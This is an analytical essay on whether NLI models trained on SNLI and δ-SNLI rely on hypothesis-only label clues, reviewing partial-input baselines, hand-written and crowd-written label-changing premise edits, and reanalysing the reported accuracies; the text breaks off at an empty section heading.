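# Do models trained on data with shortcuts still use the full input? Evidence from edits that change the correct label

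## Inference datasets, label clues and models that see only half the input

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* means that the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. Researchers have long treated the task as a test of language understanding, because doing it well in general takes word knowledge, an understanding of negation and quantity, and common sense. In 2018, several of them found that a model could pick the right label for more than half of the examples in the two largest NLI datasets of the time without reading the premise. That left open whether a model trained on both sentences learns to use both or relies on the hypothesis alone.

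Most of this work uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In its standard example, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," since the dogs may not be puppies or chasing a stick.

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both describe the same sinking, and neutral if they describe different ones. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. The annotation guidelines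 in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a project on inference data for Hebrew, still follow this convention.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

Bowman and colleagues took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions, and showed them to about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each premise therefore came with one hypothesis per label, and the labels are almost perfectly balanced. The dataset has 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable dataset had.

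For roughly a tenth of the pairs in SNLI, four more annotators each chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended. When at least three of the five labels, including the writer's, agreed, that label became the gold label, meaning the one treated as correct. This happened for 98% of these pairs. The individual labels are therefore mostly sound, and checking examples one at a time will not reveal the problem with SNLI.

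It comes from habit. Someone who has to invent a false caption, then another, then fifty more, soon has a method. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for the traces of such methods and gave them the name they now carry. For each word and each label they computed the pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)},$$

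which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. (They added 100 to every count, so that rare words would not crowd the top of the list.)

Entailed hypotheses often use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the caption has a dog, a guitar or a beach. Neutral ones use words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" to add plausible details that the caption does not supply. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity a caption describes, and "cat" is probably common because many of the photos show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose worked example changes dogs to "animals", puts them "outdoors" and adds a stick for them to catch. Length is also a clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the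 entailed ones have seven or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. Contradictions accounted for 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping", 84% of "cat" and all of "Nobody". The researchers point out that the task did not reward workers for writing less obvious sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a similar pattern for word pairs, where "nobody is" always appears with contradiction and "going to" tends to appear with neutral, because a caption rarely shows what someone intends.

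Gururangan and colleagues stress, though, that none of these words is very frequent. There are many clues, each small, and measuring their combined effect requires a trained classifier.

### The partial-input baseline

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure as a recipe:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep. In NLI this is usually the hypothesis.
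2. Strip the other part from every example, in the training set and in the test set.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the stripped training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the stripped test set.

The majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label, scores 34.3% on the SNLI test set. If the hypotheses held no information about the labels, a hypothesis-only model could do no better.

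Three groups published hypothesis-only experiments in 2018, and all three models did far better than always guessing the majority class. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words, and got 63.3%. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% with fastText, which looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network and reached 69.0%, almost 35 points above the majority class. A year later, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% with BERT, a far more capable pretrained network. Word counting alone came within seven points of BERT, so most of the usable signal in the hypotheses must be in individual words.

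Poliak and colleagues ran their model on ten datasets and beat the majority class on six. Four of the ten show how much the outcome varies:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers write them | 69.00% | 34.28% |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Crowd workers write them | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SICK | Rules rewrite existing sentences | 56.87% | 56.87% |
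| SPR | Templates convert an older dataset | 86.57% | 65.44% |

SICK's sentences, like SNLI's, go back to Flickr30k captions, but they were produced by hand-crafted rules rather than by hurried workers. On SICK, a hypothesis-only model does no better than always guessing the most common label. Tsuchiya found the same and suspects that the difference in how the sentences were written explains the bias in SNLI.

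Results on SPR are harder to interpret because a hypothesis-only score doesn't separate knowledge about the world from quirks of annotation. For instance, some SPR hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient in an event, and the model correctly accepts this for experts and rejects it for a campaign. It can do this with knowledge about the world, though the designers of an inference test may not want to measure that either.

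### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to split the test set into *easy* examples, which it labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, and *hard* examples, which it does not. They retrained three strong NLI models of the time on full input and scored them on each part. The best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two also dropped by 20 points or slightly more from easy to hard. Tsuchiya made his own split with naive Bayes and found larger drops in two simpler networks, from 87.8% to 57.8% and from 90.1% to 65.6%.

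Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", a stronger claim than their results support. The hard subset contains only examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a full-input model that had merely learned the same rule would score zero there, but the full-input model scored 72.7%. Feng and colleagues found similar evidence for BERT, which scored 88.3% with the premise and 70.1% without it. They warn that this 18-point gain, which must come from the premise, doesn't necessarily come from inference.

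The split cannot show how a full-input model handles the easy two thirds of examples. In those, the clue and the premise point to the same label, so the model could reach the correct answer from either one. The drop on hard examples could occur because the model relies on clues, or because some of those examples are presumably more difficult even for a model that always uses the premise.

### The clues survive a change of author

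Hypotheses written by language models can contain stronger label clues than those written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers, along with a third of the training premises. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers trained on the output reached between 86% and 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written counterpart.

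The models' hypotheses have their own patterns, which recur more consistently than those in human writing. GPT-4 often used the phrase "swimming in a pool" to create contradictions, and it occurs more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs. Mistral used sitting on a bench about as often. For each of the three models, a naive Bayes classifier that saw only the ten most informative words scored above 60%. Surprisingly, a BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human ones (72%), so the clues in the two sets overlap heavily.

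These figures come from 2023 models, a single prompt and unfiltered output. Most people who build datasets this way filter the output, as Proebsting and Poliak urge them to. Proebsting and Poliak do not establish how much such clues harm models trained on the data.

### "Can ignore" and "does ignore"

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, call the part of the input that contains the artifact the *target* ($T$) and the rest the *context* ($C$). In NLI, the target is the hypothesis and the context is the premise. A partial-input baseline $g$ learns to predict the label $y$ from $T$ alone, while a full-input model $f$ learns to predict $y$ from $C$ and $T$ together.

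High accuracy for $g$ shows that $T$ contains information about $y$ in this dataset, so $f$ can ignore the premise on many examples and still be right. It doesn't show whether $f$ does ignore the premise, because $g$ is a different model that was never given one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point.

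Srikanth and Rudinger offer a thought experiment. A person who has to learn the task from examples with the premises removed will learn the clues, because there is nothing else to learn from. The same person, given the complete examples, may well learn the task properly even though the clues are still there. This shows that the inference from $g$ to $f$ is invalid, but it gives no reason to think that a neural network learns the way a person would.

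In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks outside NLI in which a language model, the judge, must find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the faulty step is almost always the last one with any written reasoning, a by-product of how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors. Picking that step is right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, with no training on the benchmark, scored only 58.8%, and its accuracy fell by about four points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after the error. Judges they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% or more on the original runs, but the same added text lowered their accuracy by between 31 and 99 points. Every judge could have used the cue, but only the fine-tuned ones had come to depend on it. Models trained on SNLI are also fine-tuned on a benchmark's labels, so it is reasonable to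 worry that they depend on shortcuts, even if hypothesis-only accuracy is poor evidence that they do.

### Why deleting the premise does not settle it

One can also test the full-input model $f$ by removing the premise only at test time. Tsuchiya did this with his two networks by replacing every word of every premise with the unknown-word symbol. They still labeled 66.0% and 56.7% of his easy examples correctly, well above chance. He concluded that on such examples the networks predict labels from the hypothesis and do no inference.

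But neither network had been trained on premises made up entirely of unknown words. A network must output some label even when the premise is blank, so it could rely on the hypothesis then and still use the premise whenever there is one. In Tsuchiya's results, the networks scored 87.8% and 90.1% on the same examples with the premises in place, so blanking the premises lowered their scores by 22 and 33 points. The networks may have relied heavily on the premises even for easy examples, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted their predictions. Elazar and colleagues reject the method because it cannot separate how a model uses the premise from how it behaves on input unlike its training data.

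Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the objection more carefully. They accept that removing part of the input causes the change in a given trained model's prediction, but they question what the new prediction reflects. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If BERT's mask symbol replaces the word, the model still returns an answer, but no training example bore on that answer. It depends on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings, so it does not show what the model learned from data.

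They also showed that the effect is large. They trained some BERT models on SNLI in the usual way, and others on a mixture of normal examples and copies with most of the words removed. On inputs with random words missing, the second group was up to 22.9 points more accurate. How much a model seems to need the missing words thus depends heavily on whether its training included incomplete inputs. But adding such inputs to the training data does not solve the problem here, because it again produces a different model from the one in question.

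Deleting part of the input can also make a dataset look freer of clues than it is. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, tests two large Gemma models on the hypotheses alone. It reports F1 scores of 21–29%, where guessing would give about 33%, and takes this as a sign that the data are robust against simple artifacts. That conclusion needs step three of the recipe, because a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark's own hypotheses has had no chance to learn their clues and would be expected to score low whether or not the clues exist.

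### Changing the premise instead

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a common way to reduce the problem by replacing the missing part with something that could plausibly have appeared with the rest of the input. For NLI, that means another premise. Choosing a premise that changes the correct label produces a *label-changing edit*.

The premise "A woman is slicing onions in a restaurant kitchen" and the hypothesis "The woman is sleeping" have the gold label contradiction, which the word "sleeping" suggests even without the premise. If the premise changes to "A woman is snoring under a blanket on the sofa" and the hypothesis stays the same, the gold label becomes entailment. A hypothesis-only model must give the same answer both times because its input has not changed, and so must a full-input model that relies only on the word "sleeping". A full-input model that uses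 the premise should switch from contradiction to entailment. Both premises are ordinary captions like those in SNLI, so this test largely avoids the objection to blanked-out input.

The edit takes an example on which clue and premise agree and makes them disagree, providing a test that the easy subset could not. A model might also switch its prediction after any change of wording, so the test needs a control. A *label-preserving edit*, such as "A woman is chopping onions in the kitchen of a restaurant", should leave the prediction at contradiction. In 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger wrote label-changing edits by hand to find out what RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, predicts when the premise and the clue point to different labels.

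## Premises edited by hand: the 2022 test of RoBERTa

Srikanth and Rudinger ran this test on ordinary NLI, using examples from SNLI, and on defeasible inference, in which an extra sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely.

### Defeasible inference

An inference is *defeasible* if new information can weaken it without contradicting anything known before. Someone who hears that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant may suppose that he is eating. If they then hear that he is browsing a menu, they will think it less likely that he is eating, though he is still in the restaurant. By contrast, if a premise entails a hypothesis, adding sentences to the premise never cancels the entailment.

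Rudinger and several colleagues built a dataset of such cases, δ-NLI, in 2020. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis that is neutral given the premise, and a third sentence called the *update*. An update is a *strengthener* if it would make the hypothesis seem more likely to a human reader, and a *weakener* if it would make the hypothesis seem less likely. The model has to classify each update as one or the other. In the restaurant example, the sentence about the menu is a weakener.

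Crowd workers wrote each update for a requested label, much as others had written SNLI's hypotheses, and the updates again contained clues to the label. A RoBERTa model that saw only the update beat the majority baseline by 15 points. In δ-NLI, then, the update is the target, and the premise and hypothesis together are the context, which a model could skip. This differs from SNLI, where the hypothesis is the part with the clues.

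δ-NLI extends three older datasets. Srikanth and Rudinger trained on all of it, about 200,000 examples, but tested only on the portion that extends SNLI. This portion, δ-SNLI, has 1,837 test examples.

### Confidence with and without the context

For each dataset they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a network with 125 million parameters, once on the targets alone and once on the full input. These were the accuracies on the unedited test sets:

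| Input | SNLI | δ-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Context and target | 0.91 | 0.82 |

In the paper's version of this table, the partial input is labeled "C", for context. This must be a slip, because the text defines the partial-input baseline as a model that sees only the target, T. The scores also fit that definition. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so a model that saw only premises could hardly score above one third, well below the reported 0.70.

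Srikanth and Rudinger then compared the probability that each model gave to the correct label, which they call its confidence. They plotted each test example as a point, with the target-only model's confidence on the horizontal axis and the full-input model's on the vertical. If context had no effect, the points would lie along the diagonal. The points clustered above it, so the full-input model tended to be more confident in the correct label.

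The researchers treat this as a hint, and it is only weak evidence. They had calibrated both models, adjusting the probabilities to match how often each model is right. A calibrated model with 91% accuracy will be more confident on average than one with 70%, so the plots mostly reflect the difference in accuracy. The plots also compare two separately trained models, so they don't show what the full-input model does with a clue when it has one. The second experiment therefore keeps the full-input model and changes its input.

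### Six hundred edits

The edits had to start from examples on which a shortcut would work. To find them, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the target-only RoBERTa and a bag-of-words classifier on the test sets. The classifier received the full input but only added up evidence from single words and phrases of up to four words. An example qualified if either model predicted its label correctly.

The two authors drew 50 qualifying SNLI examples at random for each of the six possible label changes. One of them then rewrote each premise to make the new label correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. For δ-SNLI, the author rewrote the hypothesis to turn 150 strengtheners into weakeners and 150 weakeners into strengtheners, leaving the premise and the update unchanged.

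In one SNLI example, the premise describes a girl with a pink hat walking an ox in a green field. The hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The gold label is contradiction, since she is on foot in a green field. In the edited premise, the same girl sits on an ox that is "carrying her through the middle of the Sahara". This makes the hypothesis true, so the label becomes entailment.

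The new premise contains neither "desert" nor "riding", so a model that gets the item right must have connected the Sahara with a desert, and it probably also connected sitting on a moving ox with riding it.

In one δ-SNLI example, an audience listens to a concert in the dark. The hypothesis is that the concert takes place at night, and the update is "Blackout curtains cover the windows." The update is a weakener because blackout curtains would be unnecessary after sunset. When the hypothesis is edited to say that the concert takes place during the day, the same update becomes a strengthener. Another edit changes a boy who doesn't want to see his reflection into one who does. Reversing a hypothesis is a convenient way to edit because evidence against the old hypothesis supports the new one.

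The other author then labeled all 600 edited items without seeing the original label or the intended one. Srikanth and Rudinger report their agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI, which by the usual convention counts as substantial agreement.

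The raw agreement rates are easier to interpret. Each intended label occurs equally often, so chance agreement is one third for SNLI and one half for δ-SNLI. Solving for $p_o$ gives raw agreement of 85% on the SNLI edits and 88% on the δ-SNLI edits. With 300 items in each set, the second author therefore chose a different label from the intended one for about 44 SNLI items and 36 δ-SNLI items. The paper mentions no removals, and the final set still has 600 items, so the results probably include these disputed items.

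### Accuracy after the edit

Srikanth and Rudinger ran the full-input RoBERTa models on the edited items without any further training. On SNLI, the share of items for which the model predicted the new label was:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

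On δ-SNLI the model scored 0.76 when a weakener became a strengthener and 0.75 the other way round. (The conference poster by Srikanth and Rudinger gives 0.75 and 0.72, without explaining the difference.)

The SNLI cells average 73%, or 220 correct out of 300. The paper describes the models as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy on edited examples", which is true of the averages and of seven of the eight cells. The exception is the neutral examples that became entailments, where the model got 21 of 50 right. The appendix does say that this category was the hardest, and its plots show that the model often kept answering neutral.

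Each cell has only 50 items, so the individual scores are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.06 for a score of 0.76 and 0.07 for 0.42. A 95% interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.64 to 0.88, so the four SNLI cells between 0.76 and 0.78 are indistinguishable. The interval around 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.56. That cell is 0.34 below the next lowest, a gap of more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

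The δ-SNLI cells have 150 items each and a standard error of 3.5 points, calculated as if the items were independent. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, a later study of the same data, found that 1,761 of the test examples came from only 193 different premise-hypothesis pairs. Some of the 300 edited items must therefore have started from the same pair, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

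The reported accuracies on edited items are also biased upward because, according to the appendix, the tables give the best of five training runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The paper gives neither the mean nor the spread, so the size of the bias is unknown. It also doesn't say whether one run was best overall or each cell comes from its own best run, in which case no single model produced the whole table.

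### What a model that ignored the premise would score

The edit changes the premise and the correct label but leaves the target as it was, so a model that reads only the target must repeat its earlier answer. On items it had right before the edit, it therefore scores zero afterward. The 33% expected from guessing among three labels is far too high a standard for such a model on these items.

The actual expected score is a little above zero, because an example could also qualify through the bag-of-words classifier. Let $q$ be the share of the edited items whose original label the target-only model predicted correctly. The model is now wrong on all of these. On the rest, it had predicted some other label, which may match the new one. With two labels, it always matches, so the score after the edit is $1-q$. With three labels, if the errors are split evenly between the other two, the score is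 $(1-q)/2$.

The paper doesn't report $q$, but the selection rule sets a minimum for it. The target-only RoBERTa was right on 70% of the SNLI test set, and all of those examples qualified, so it was right on at least 70% of the qualifying examples. Its expected score on the SNLI edits is therefore at most about 15%. The same reasoning gives at most 35% on δ-SNLI, where the target-only model's original accuracy was 65%. Both limits are loose because they assume that every test example qualified.

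Compared with these figures, 73% and 75.5% are strong results. A model that ignores the context gives the same answer to both versions of an item, so it can be right on at most one, and its accuracies before and after the edit can't add up to more than 100%. The full-input RoBERTa scored 91% on the SNLI test set and 73% on the edited items. If it did at least as well on the original versions of those items as on the whole test set, it got both versions right for at least 64% of them, which means the new premise moved its prediction from the old label to the new one on most items. Even the cell at 0.42 is well above what a model could score from the hypothesis alone.

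The same selection makes the bag-of-words results look more impressive than they are. Srikanth and Rudinger also ran the full-input bag-of-words classifier on the edited items, to check that the new premises contained no simple word cues and that the items were hard enough. It scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI. Random guessing would score 33% and 50%, so difficulty alone cannot explain these results. On δ-SNLI, which has only two labels, the classifier must have given the old label about three times out of four.

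Part of the reason is that many items were selected because this classifier had labeled them correctly. It adds up evidence from each word, so the words of an unchanged hypothesis still count toward the old label. A similar classifier not used in the selection might well have scored higher. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the new labels can be predicted from individual words in the new premises.

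It does not exclude clues that depend on a pair of words, one in each sentence, because adding up separate words can't capture them. Feng and colleagues had shown that SNLI contains such clues. They gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, and it could then solve some examples that it couldn't solve without that word. In one of them, adding the noun "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, which no person would infer from a camera. Similarly, a model could get the ox example right partly through a learned association between "Sahara" and "desert". It would be using the premise, but few people would call that reasoning about the girl and the ox.

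### Why accuracy fell from 91% to 73%

The full-input model still did 18 points worse on the SNLI edits than on the test set. The real drop may be larger, because the edited items came from examples that a simple model could solve. The full-input model was probably right on more than 91% of those originals, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on them. On δ-SNLI the drop was smaller, from 82% to about 75.5%.

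A plausible cause of these errors is the clue in the hypothesis, which favors the wrong label after the edit. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest this for some of the δ-SNLI errors. In a small group of examples, the model was very confident in the original label and stayed confident in it after the edit. They attribute this to strong clues in the update that go beyond single words, but they did not test the idea. Because δ-SNLI has only two labels, every error is a return to the old label, whatever the cause. SNLI is more informative because the model could also wrongly choose the third label. In the neutral-to-entailment plot, much of the probability stays on neutral, which is consistent with the clue causing the errors.

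But that category may also be hard for another reason. *NLI under the Microscope* breaks each hypothesis into its smallest separate statements and explains how their labels determine the label of the whole. The premise entails the hypothesis if it entails every statement, and contradicts it if it contradicts at least one. The label is neutral if the premise contradicts none of the statements but does not entail all of them.

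The study's example of a neutral hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee", for a premise in which two young men climb a tree. The premise leaves open whether they are brothers, whether they are trying to get something down and whether it is a Frisbee. An editor can turn this into a contradiction just by making the climbers strangers to each other, but turning it into an entailment requires adding that they are brothers and that they are climbing to get their Frisbee down. If the editor leaves out one of these details, neutral is still the correct label, but a model that predicts neutral is marked wrong.

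This could explain why neutral examples were much harder to move to entailment (0.42) than to contradiction (0.78). It fits less well with the 0.90 for contradictions that became entailments, because those new premises also have to support every part of the hypothesis. Both results would make sense if neutral hypotheses contain more unsupported details, which is plausible because SNLI's workers often wrote them by adding details to the caption. The published figures can't separate this explanation from the effect of the clue, but the evaluation set is public, so one could check how many of the 29 errors are items whose label the two authors disputed.

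Disputed labels probably lowered the score in other cells as well. In the paper's neutral-to-contradiction example, the hypothesis is that a girl "debates eating at a certain restaurant", and in the edited premise she is enjoying food at her favorite one. She has presumably made up her mind, but a reader could also decide that the premise leaves the matter open.

SNLI's validation data allow a rough estimate of the effect of label noise. Bowman and colleagues report that individual annotators chose the writer's intended label 85.8% of the time, almost the same as the 85% for the edits. By that measure, the edits are about as clear as ordinary SNLI pairs. The SNLI test set is cleaner, though, because its gold labels come from a vote of five people. The majority disagreed with the writer in 6.8% of the validated pairs, and another 2% had no majority. If the edits are similar, a vote would have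 changed or removed about 9% of their labels, and a model that always gave the majority label would score only about 91% on them. Label noise could therefore account for up to half of the 18-point drop.

The edits may also have been hard because they were unusual. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which rarely describe scenes like a girl on an ox in the Sahara. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, give some evidence on the effect of new wording. They had crowd workers rephrase the updates of 250 δ-SNLI examples without changing the label, and kept 1,980 paraphrases. RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the 2022 model, scored 86.7% on the original test set and an estimated 84.6% on paraphrases, corrected for how the examples were chosen. For two phrasings of the same problem, the model was right on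 both or wrong on both about 90% of the time.

New wording alone thus caused a drop of about two points, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 18-point drop on SNLI. The comparison is loose, though, because Srikanth and colleagues reworded the target and kept the scene, whereas the 2022 edits rewrote the context and often changed the scene altogether.

Two more sets of edits would have better distinguished these causes. One would make the same label changes to examples that neither screening model had solved, where no obvious clue supports the old label. If accuracy there were also around 73%, the edits themselves would be hard, and if it were close to 91%, the clue would be the likely cause. The other set would edit examples without changing the correct label. *DeltaLogic* (2026), a benchmark that edits the premises of logic problems, includes such controls and reports two error rates.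 *Inertia* is how often a model keeps the old label when it should change, and *over-flip* is how often it changes its answer when the label should stay the same. On δ-SNLI, the 2022 model's inertia was about 24%, but its over-flip rate is unknown.

The test was also narrow. One person wrote all the edits, and the test covered only one kind of network and two datasets, both derived from photo captions. Srikanth and Rudinger note that they included neither MultiNLI nor medical text. The basic result doesn't depend on this one editor, since BERT also followed many premise edits that crowd workers wrote for an earlier project.

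### Using the context and relying on clues

The title of the 2022 paper says that NLI models can ignore context, "but they don't", which is a stronger claim than the one in the text, that full-input models overcome the clues "in many, but not all, cases". The results support only the weaker claim. Under that claim, a model could follow a clear premise and still benefit from clues when the premise is less helpful.

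Recent evidence suggests that RoBERTa does both. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the premises and hypotheses of MultiNLI. RoBERTa-base, trained on intact examples, kept 72% of its margin over chance. On ANLI, whose writers had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24%.

Deleting words produces unnatural input, so any single score of this kind should be treated with caution. A model might also remember MultiNLI's examples from its pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis added 368 newly written or collected pairs that none of the models could have seen. Some followed MultiNLI's instructions, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight large language models they tested kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others.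 Both groups had lost their nouns, so unnatural input alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers instead removed function words, which carry many of the clues, the advantage reversed. Elazar and colleagues, who covered more tasks and datasets than the 2022 paper, likewise conclude that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

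Models have become much better at δ-SNLI since 2022. In *NLI under the Microscope*, GPT-4o got 92.6% of the unedited examples right, compared with 83.6% for people in the original study. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked language models for the probability of a δ-SNLI hypothesis before and after an update. In all 15 model configurations, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the probability moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the annotated direction.

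Jhang's test varies the update and keeps the premise and hypothesis fixed, the reverse of the 2022 edits. It shows that the models react to the update. It is less certain that they weigh the update against the hypothesis, because its wording can hint at its direction without the rest of the example.

A model can also give the correct label while misjudging the part of the hypothesis that the label depends on. In *NLI under the Microscope*, the models judged how an update affected each part of the hypothesis as well as the whole. When GPT-4o misjudged the part that the update affected most, it still gave the correct overall label 75.5% of the time.

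Srikanth and Rudinger allow that a model can use the context without reasoning from it. They claim that using the full input is necessary for "true inference" and that models trained on data full of clues can meet this condition, but they do not try to say what would be sufficient. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score does not show whether a full-input model ignores the context.

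## Edits by crowd workers and experts, and training on them

Three years before Srikanth and Rudinger published their test, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite thousands of SNLI sentences, changing the correct label with as few edits as possible. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* describes this work, in which the workers also edited film reviews to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive. In SNLI they edited both premises and hypotheses, and comparing the two kinds of edit gives a separate measure of how much a model relies on the clue in the hypothesis.

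### Editing one sentence at a time

Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 SNLI pairs at random, balanced across the three labels. Workers rewrote only the premise in one task and only the hypothesis in another. Each task called for two new versions, one for each of the other two labels, so every original could yield four edited pairs. Workers spent about four minutes on each revision and were paid 65 cents for it.

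In one original pair, the premise describes an Indian man standing on the bank of a river, and the hypothesis "He is fishing" is neutral. A worker turned the pair into a contradiction by giving the man "only a camera". In another pair, a man with glasses raises his eyebrows, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which is an entailment. That edit also removed the word "no", a typical clue to contradiction.

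Three other workers then judged each new pair. When all three agreed, the researchers followed their decision, and otherwise the researchers checked the pair themselves. They kept an original pair only if it had valid edits of both sentences for both new labels, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set has 3,332 revised premises and 3,332 revised hypotheses, and the test set has 800 of each.

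The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on various mixtures of original and edited pairs. These were its accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
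| 6,600 revisions of both kinds | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 1,670 originals and their 6,600 revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

### The 20-point gap

After training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT scored 20 points lower on revised premises than on revised hypotheses. Reliance on clues in the hypothesis would produce such a gap, because editing the premise leaves those clues in place, while editing the hypothesis may remove or replace them.

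Kaushik and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses alone, and its scores show how strong this effect can be. It got 69.0% on original pairs, 53.2% on revised hypotheses and 15.4% on revised premises. The last score is close to the 15.5% predicted by the formula $(1-q)/2$ from the previous section for a model with an original accuracy of 69%. The network's scores on the two kinds of edit differed by about 38 points. BERT's gap was about half as large.

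Most of the 20-point gap seems to come from what BERT learned from the original data, rather than from revised premises being harder to understand. When BERT had trained on revisions of both kinds (the lower rows of the table), it scored 64.6% on revised premises and 67.8% on revised hypotheses, a gap of only three points. The comparison isn't perfect, because training on revisions also made BERT familiar with the way these workers edit.

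Training BERT on more original data raised its accuracy on revised premises from 39.7% with 1,670 pairs to 44.6% with 8,300 and 54.3% with 500,000. BERT therefore learned to make some use of the premise from SNLI, despite the dataset's clues. But accuracy on revised hypotheses rose by about the same amount, and the gap between the two stayed at 20 to 22 points, so the extra data did not visibly reduce BERT's dependence on the clues.

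BERT did better on revised premises than Kaushik and colleagues suggest when they write that it "fails" on them. Each original hypothesis in the test set comes with three premises, the original and two revised ones, and each premise makes a different label correct, so a model that ignores the premise gets one of the three right. The hypothesis-only network's scores fit this, since its accuracy with the original premise plus twice its accuracy with revised premises is 0.690 + 2 × 0.154, almost exactly 1. If BERT was as accurate on the original pairs that workers edited as on original pairs overall, the same sum for BERT is 1.52 with 1,670 training pairs, 1.67 with 8,300 and 1.99 with 500,000. The BERT trained on 500,000 pairs therefore got about two of the three right on average, twice as many as it could have without the premise.

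Some of its apparent errors are probably due to wrong labels. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, had three new annotators label each edit in a sample of these crowd edits and took the majority vote. The vote matched the intended label for only 82.6% of the edits, and for 73.4% of the contradictions that workers had tried to make neutral. If those votes are right, a perfect model would score about 83% on such edits.

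### Why RoBERTa scored 73%

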